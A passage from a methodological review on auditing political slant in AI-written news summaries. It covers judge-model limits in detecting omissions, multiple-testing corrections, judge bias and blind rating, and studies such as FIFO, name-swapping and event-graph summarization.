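| 4. Score | Scores selection, framing and foregrounding separately | Letting one kind of slant hide another |
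| 5. Compare | Sets the gap between viewpoints against the gap between repeated runs of one prompt | Treating ordinary variation as an effect of the viewpoint |
| 6. Test | Tests the gap over many matched articles and corrects for the number of tests | Generalizing from one odd article, or reporting only a fluke |
| 7. Check | Has people rate a sample without knowing which prompt produced which summary | Trusting a judge model's mistakes, or raters who see what they expect |

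Xia and colleagues followed much of this procedure in their audit of browser summaries, but they didn't assign a viewpoint. They opened a new conversation for each article so that one summary could not influence the next. They scored articles and summaries with the same tools, compared each summary with its own article, corrected for multiple tests and had people check a sample. But they collected only one summary per article from each browser, so they couldn't measure how much a browser's summary would change on a second request.

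Summaries of equal length can be hard to obtain. Zhou and Tan found small but significant differences in length between summaries of articles that differed only in a politician's name. They divided their word counts by the length of the summary, which is reasonable for comparing vocabulary but works less well for comparing facts, because a longer summary has room for minor facts that a shorter one has to drop. Researchers who measure which facts summaries include should set a narrow word range and repeat the request whenever a summary falls outside it.

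### What faithfulness checks miss

The usual check on a summary compares its claims with the article but doesn't look for what the summary omits. Xia and colleagues had GPT-5.5 split each summary into sentences and decide whether the article supported each one. On average, the article supported 82.8 percent of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5 percent, and the other 14.7 percent could not be verified from it. GPT-5.5's labels matched human labels on 94 percent of 880 sentences, so the check is good evidence about false statements. But it would give the left-conditioned wage summary a perfect score, even though that summary omits the 300 lost jobs.

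Judge models are unreliable at detecting omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested eight judge designs on 500 pairs of medical consultation notes, each containing a complete note and a flawed copy. In 298 pairs the copy lacked a particular fact, and in 202 it contained something added or altered. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling the two notes apart when the copy had an addition or alteration, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it had an omission. The researchers attribute this gap to the fact that an omission leaves no text for the judge to examine.

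Judge models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, which is why step 2 splits the article as well as the summary. They still missed most omissions. One version flagged 24.6 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of the complete ones. Another flagged 36.9 percent, with 6.2 percent false alarms. Both failed when the note repeated the missing fact under another heading. These rates are for notes on consultations and may differ for summaries of news articles, but finding few omissions with a judge model does not show that there were few.

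Fox and colleagues also found that human-written notes are unreliable references. All 98 of the clinicians' reference notes they examined differed from their transcripts in at least one important way, and most of the discrepancies in the larger collection were missing facts. Step 3 therefore matches summaries to the article as well as to a reference. *References Matter* (2025) reports that model-written summaries vary far less than summaries by different people, so they can't easily replace human references.

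Someone also has to decide which facts matter. Two models that graded the importance of medical details without written rules agreed barely more than chance (a kappa of 0.177). With a written rubric, a different pair of models grading different details reached a kappa of 0.662, so the rubric may explain only part of the difference.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) proposes a way to find omissions without searching the summary. The researcher replaces a fact in the source with a plausible alternative and measures how much this lowers the likelihood a language model assigns to the summary. If the wage article said 3,000 jobs instead of 300, a summary that mentions 300 jobs would become much less likely, while the likelihood of one that omits the forecast would hardly change. Changing a word can also alter the likelihood for reasons unrelated to the fact, so the method needs its own checks.

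### Telling slant from chance

In an earlier example, a model kept the 300 job losses in three of ten left-wing summaries and nine of ten right-wing ones. If the viewpoint made no difference and 12 of the 20 summaries contained the fact, a gap at least this large would occur about 2 percent of the time (2 × 1,245 / 125,970). The result is statistically significant by the common 5 percent standard.

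But a researcher who tests all eight facts in the wage article has eight chances of a false positive. If the tests were independent, at least one would pass the 5 percent threshold by luck about a third of the time (1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34), even if viewpoint had no effect. Holm's method, which Xia and colleagues used, corrects for this. It compares the smallest of the eight probabilities with 0.05 / 8 = 0.00625, the next with 0.05 / 7, and so on, and stops at the first that fails. The job losses, at 0.02, would fail. One article with ten runs per viewpoint is too little evidence when all eight facts are tested.

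Running the same article more times helps only up to a point, because it shows how the model treats that article rather than news in general. With 100 articles and ten runs per prompt, the sample size for a claim about news in general is 100, not 1,000. The researcher can average each article's ten runs under each prompt, then compare the left and right averages across articles.

Repeated runs also provide the baseline for step 5. *Reexamining zero-shot summarization* (2026) sends a model the same prompt several times and measures the similarity of every pair of summaries. A researcher can likewise count the facts each pair shares. As in the earlier example of cited sources, the viewpoint has changed which facts the model selects only if a left-wing and a right-wing summary share clearly fewer facts than two summaries from the same viewpoint do.

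### Biased judges and blind checks

A judge model can have a political lean too. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), three judges scored a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced text on a scale where positive numbers mean left. The left-leaning text averaged 50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3 and the balanced one 15.5. Either the judges rated a balanced text as moderately left, or the text was less balanced than the researchers thought. The judges' scores agreed closely, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem.

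Subtracting the score of the right-wing summaries from that of the left-wing ones cancels a constant error of this kind, but the error remains when a researcher measures whether the default summary leans. A judge with an offset of 15.5 would score a neutral default summary as left-leaning.

Labels can also change a judge model's scores. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports that a judge from Anthropic scored texts 0.279 points higher on average when a label credited them to a rival company's model, while Google's judge scored such texts 0.175 points lower. The judge should therefore not be shown which model wrote a summary or which viewpoint the prompt assigned.

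*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in political conflicts, took several precautions against bias in its judges. Its main judge came from a company whose models were not under test. A judge from another company rescored every pair of answers, and both judges rescored some pairs with the countries' identities hidden. Two people also rated 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores. The two judges ranked the models consistently, and hiding the countries changed the scores only slightly. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) took politicians' ideology from experts' codings of their parties. If language models had decided which politicians were left or right, their own biases would have shaped the categories used to look for bias.

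Human ratings are an imperfect standard as well. Fu and colleagues compared the average score of three judge models with the average of three human raters on 100 political commentaries. The correlation was 0.626, so the models' scores accounted for about 39 percent of the variation in the human ones (0.626²), though the researchers had chosen the condition in which the models agreed least. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that human raters agreed with each other about a text's stance (a correlation of 0.77) about as much as judge models did (0.79). Judge models can thus agree with each other as much as people do and still disagree with people about particular texts.

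Blind rating works less well when the slant is strong, because raters can guess the prompt from the summary's partisan phrases. When measuring selection, raters can avoid this problem by marking each fact on a list as present or absent. They can't judge framing this way, so it helps to recruit raters from both sides and report their scores separately.

### FIFO: how often summaries are framed

Pastorino and Moosavi's *Frame In, Frame Out* introduced FIFO, a dataset for estimating how often models frame the news. It contains 15,499 summaries that 27 systems generated from BBC articles. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo, each labeled every summary as framed or not framed, and the summary received the majority label.

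An expert in linguistics then labeled 320 of the summaries and settled uncertain cases with a second expert. The jury's agreement with these labels was a kappa of 0.616. The two experts did not label the summaries independently, so there is no measure of agreement between experts to compare this figure with.

The researchers used the expert labels to correct the jury. The experts found framing in 77.8 percent of the summaries that the jury had called framed, and in 16.3 percent of those it had called not framed. If the jury calls a share *p* of a system's summaries framed, the corrected estimate is

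0.778*p* + 0.163(1 − *p*) = 0.163 + 0.615*p*.

If the jury calls 60 percent framed, the estimate is 0.163 + 0.615 × 0.6 = 0.532, or about 53 percent.

That would be an ordinary result for political news, where the same method finds framing in about 53 percent of human-written summaries. In health and science, the human figure is 31 percent. Nearly all of the larger, more capable models exceeded the human rate in political news, and many did in health and science. Smaller models often stayed below it, partly because their summaries were too poor to convey much of an interpretation. Models given extra training on the BBC summaries had lower rates than the same models without it.

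The corrected estimates can only fall between 16.3 and 77.8 percent, so a system that never framed anything would still appear to do so in about one summary in six. Both limits also depend on how common framing was among the 320 summaries, so they can be misleading for a system that frames much more or much less often.

Suppose a jury correctly classifies 80 percent of both framed and unframed summaries, and the researchers calculate their correction from a sample in which half the summaries are framed. The estimate is then 0.2 + 0.6*p*.

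| System | Truly framed | Jury calls framed | FIFO-style estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 10% | 26% | 35.6% |

A real difference of 40 points shrinks to about 14. The correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) instead uses how often the judge labels each kind of text correctly. It subtracts the false-alarm rate from the share of texts the judge labeled as framed, then divides the result by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. For system B this gives (0.26 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.10, the true rate.

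Using one correction for every system works only if the judge is equally accurate on every system's text. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when it isn't. One judge did only slightly better than guessing on one model's answers to biology questions but considerably better on another model's. In the worse of the two subjects Fiedler studied, applying one correction to both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. FIFO applies one correction to all 27 systems. Its 320 labels average about 12 per system, too few to check whether the jury was equally accurate on all of them. FIFO also applies the correction to the human-written summaries, although all 320 labeled summaries came from models.

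Length may also explain part of the difference between models and people, because a system that writes more than the BBC's single sentence has more room to frame. Framed texts averaged 147 words and unframed ones 83, but the correlation between length and framing was weak (0.19).

Most of the systems are old, including GPT-2, BART and T5, and the summaries come from two collections published in 2024, so FIFO can't show how often current models frame the news. It also doesn't measure slant in the sense used here, because nobody assigned the systems a viewpoint and the label "framed" doesn't record which side the framing favors. A researcher could adapt the method by having models summarize the same articles from the left, from the right and with no assigned viewpoint, then having the jury label each summary and name the side it favors.

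### Swapping politicians' names

Zhou and Tan's 2023 name-swapping experiment is an early example of the paired tests in the previous section. They took 157,648 news articles that mentioned Donald Trump but not Joe Biden, and 85,952 that mentioned Biden but not Trump, all from 2020 and 2021. In each article they replaced the politician's name with that of Trump, Biden, Barack Obama or George W. Bush. Four programs then summarized both versions. PreSumm selected sentences from the article, while Pegasus, BART and ProphetNet wrote their own.

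The three programs that wrote their own sentences named Trump less often than any of the other presidents in the same article. They were also less likely to use the word "administration" when the article was about Trump. Most of the programs used "Vice President" more often for Biden, even in articles from 2021, when he was president. Summaries changed most when the politician was the main subject of the article.

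Zhou and Tan do not conclude that the programs were hostile to Trump. The three programs had learned to summarize from CNN and Daily Mail stories published between 2007 and 2015. Biden was vice president for most of that period and Trump held no office, so the programs may have repeated what was true then. The results are also stronger evidence that a difference exists than that it is large. With more than 150,000 pairs of articles, a difference too small for any reader to notice can be highly statistically significant.

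These programs are now of historical interest, but the design is still useful because a script can count names and titles exactly, without a judge model. The design measures how a model treats a politician. To learn how a viewpoint changes that treatment, a researcher would have to run the swap under each viewpoint.

### Matching events across articles

Comparing several articles about the same event can reveal what a journalist left out. *Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs* (Lei and Huang, 2025) used groups of three articles, one each from a left, a center and a right outlet. Trained programs marked the events in each article and linked those that referred to the same occurrence. The links show which events more than one outlet reported and which appeared in only one outlet's account.

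One group of three articles covers a court's refusal to reinstate Trump's travel ban. All three mention reinstatement, but only the right-leaning article reports Mike Pence's promise to protect Americans by "all legal means", and only the left-leaning one describes Trump as challenging constitutional checks. A version of Llama 2 trained on such groups wrote a summary that included the point about constitutional checks but left out the court's refusal. When the researchers also gave the model the map of events, its summary reported the refusal and left out the point about constitutional checks.

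The researchers measured bias over the whole collection with a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is left, center or right. They added the left and right probabilities and called the sum polarization. GPT-4's polarization score fell from 75.86 to 31.77 when they prompted it to work out the events and their relations before summarizing.

Much of that fall may have come from the sample summary that the event-reasoning prompt also gave the model to imitate. When the researchers tested GPT-3.5 with the sample alone, the score fell from 77.25 to 44.29. Adding event reasoning lowered it to 32.37, so the sample accounts for 33 of the 45 points. There is no such comparison for GPT-4. For Llama 2, which had been trained on many summaries of this kind, the map of events lowered the score only from 30.30 to 27.89.

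Human raters found Llama 2's choice of information less biased, with its score rising from 84.6 to 89.7 out of 100. They compared summaries in random order with the models' names removed, and their agreement was 0.67 on the kappa scale. Only two people, both self-described political centrists, did the rating, and they covered 50 groups of articles.

The method's ability to find omissions depends on correctly linking descriptions of the same event across articles. Each group contained about 25.6 events but only 3.4 links between articles. Many events do appear in only one article, but if a program doesn't link "rejected the bid" and "denied the request" when they describe the same event, it will count one shared event as two one-sided ones. A person should check the links before anyone counts a summary's missing events. The polarization score cannot replace that count, since it measures how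 partisan the text looks and not which events it contains.

### Comparing many summaries with and without an added attribute

In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) compared sets of summaries instead of single ones. Three small models each summarized 154 life-story interviews with Americans and listed each interviewee's core values. Each model did this five times from the interview alone and five times with an added sentence identifying the interviewee as a Black man, a Black woman, a white man or a white woman. The added sentence was always true, so any consistent difference between the two sets shows how the model used the information.

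For each value, such as resilience, the researchers calculated the share of people whose summaries mentioned it at least once with the sentence, then subtracted the share whose summaries mentioned it at least once without the sentence. With the sentence, one Llama model listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women. All three models became less likely to credit Black men with self-awareness or personal growth. The second result is more convincing because it recurred across models. Twenty values, four groups and three models make 240 comparisons, and without a correction, about a dozen would pass a 5 percent threshold by chance.

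Because the measure counts a value as present if it appears in at least one summary, it barely registers changes in how often common themes appear. A value that appears in 60 percent of single summaries will appear in at least one of five 99 percent of the time (1 − 0.4⁵), so a rise to 90 percent would have almost no effect on the result. In the wage example, job losses that appear in three of ten left-wing summaries and nine of ten right-wing ones would count as present in both. Comparing the share of summaries that contain each fact avoids this problem.

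Three psychology students who knew the interviews read eight of them in full and rated the models' summaries. They found racial stereotypes only in summaries of Black interviewees, and more gender stereotypes in summaries of men. Their ratings support the claim that the models bring biases to the stories, but do not directly confirm the effect of the added sentence, because the students rated the summaries written without it.

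The attribute in this study belongs to the person described in the text, not to the writer. A researcher could study viewpoints by replacing the sentence with one such as "You are a conservative" and keeping the rest of the design. The result would also be easier to interpret. A model could have good reasons to use a person's race, which may be relevant to their life story, but the writer's politics add no information about the events in the wage article.

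### Why studies disagree about the center

Kennedy and colleagues found that models often wrote centrist summaries when asked for partisan ones, while Huang and colleagues found too little centrist content in summaries of balanced news. Both results can be correct because the studies measured different things.

| | Kennedy and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One article | Several articles about one event |
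| Request | A left or right summary | An ordinary summary |
| Question | Did the summary reach the requested side? | Did the summary reflect its sources in equal parts? |
| Judge | Gemini 3 Pro, which chooses center too often | A small classifier trained on labeled news articles |

"Center" may also mean different things for different judges. Gemini can apply the label to any text in which it detects no clear lean. The classifier was trained on articles labeled left, center or right, so it applies the label to texts that resemble the center articles, and a text that leans neither way may not resemble them.

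One of Huang and colleagues' measures treats the classifier's probabilities for left, center and right as the shares of each leaning in a summary. Suppose the classifier gives a summary probabilities of 0.45 for left, 0.10 for center and 0.45 for right. The measure would count the summary as only 10 percent centrist, even though it falls exactly in the middle of a left-to-right scale. The low figure would reflect the classifier's uncertainty about which side the text favors, not a text that is half left and half right.

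Lei and Huang's results support the same conclusion. Their classifier, trained on the same collection of articles, gave GPT-4's ordinary summaries a center probability of only about 24 percent. That rose to 68 percent when the prompt included the sample summary and the event reasoning. For GPT-3.5, the sample alone raised it from about 23 to 56 percent. Because imitating one example can more than double a model's center score, the score probably depends heavily on style.

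Researchers could settle the matter by having both judges label both sets of summaries, along with a few hundred texts that people of different politics have rated. If Gemini labeled most of the multi-article summaries center and the classifier did not, the disagreement would come from the judges. If both judges labeled many texts center in one set and few in the other, it would come from the difference in task.
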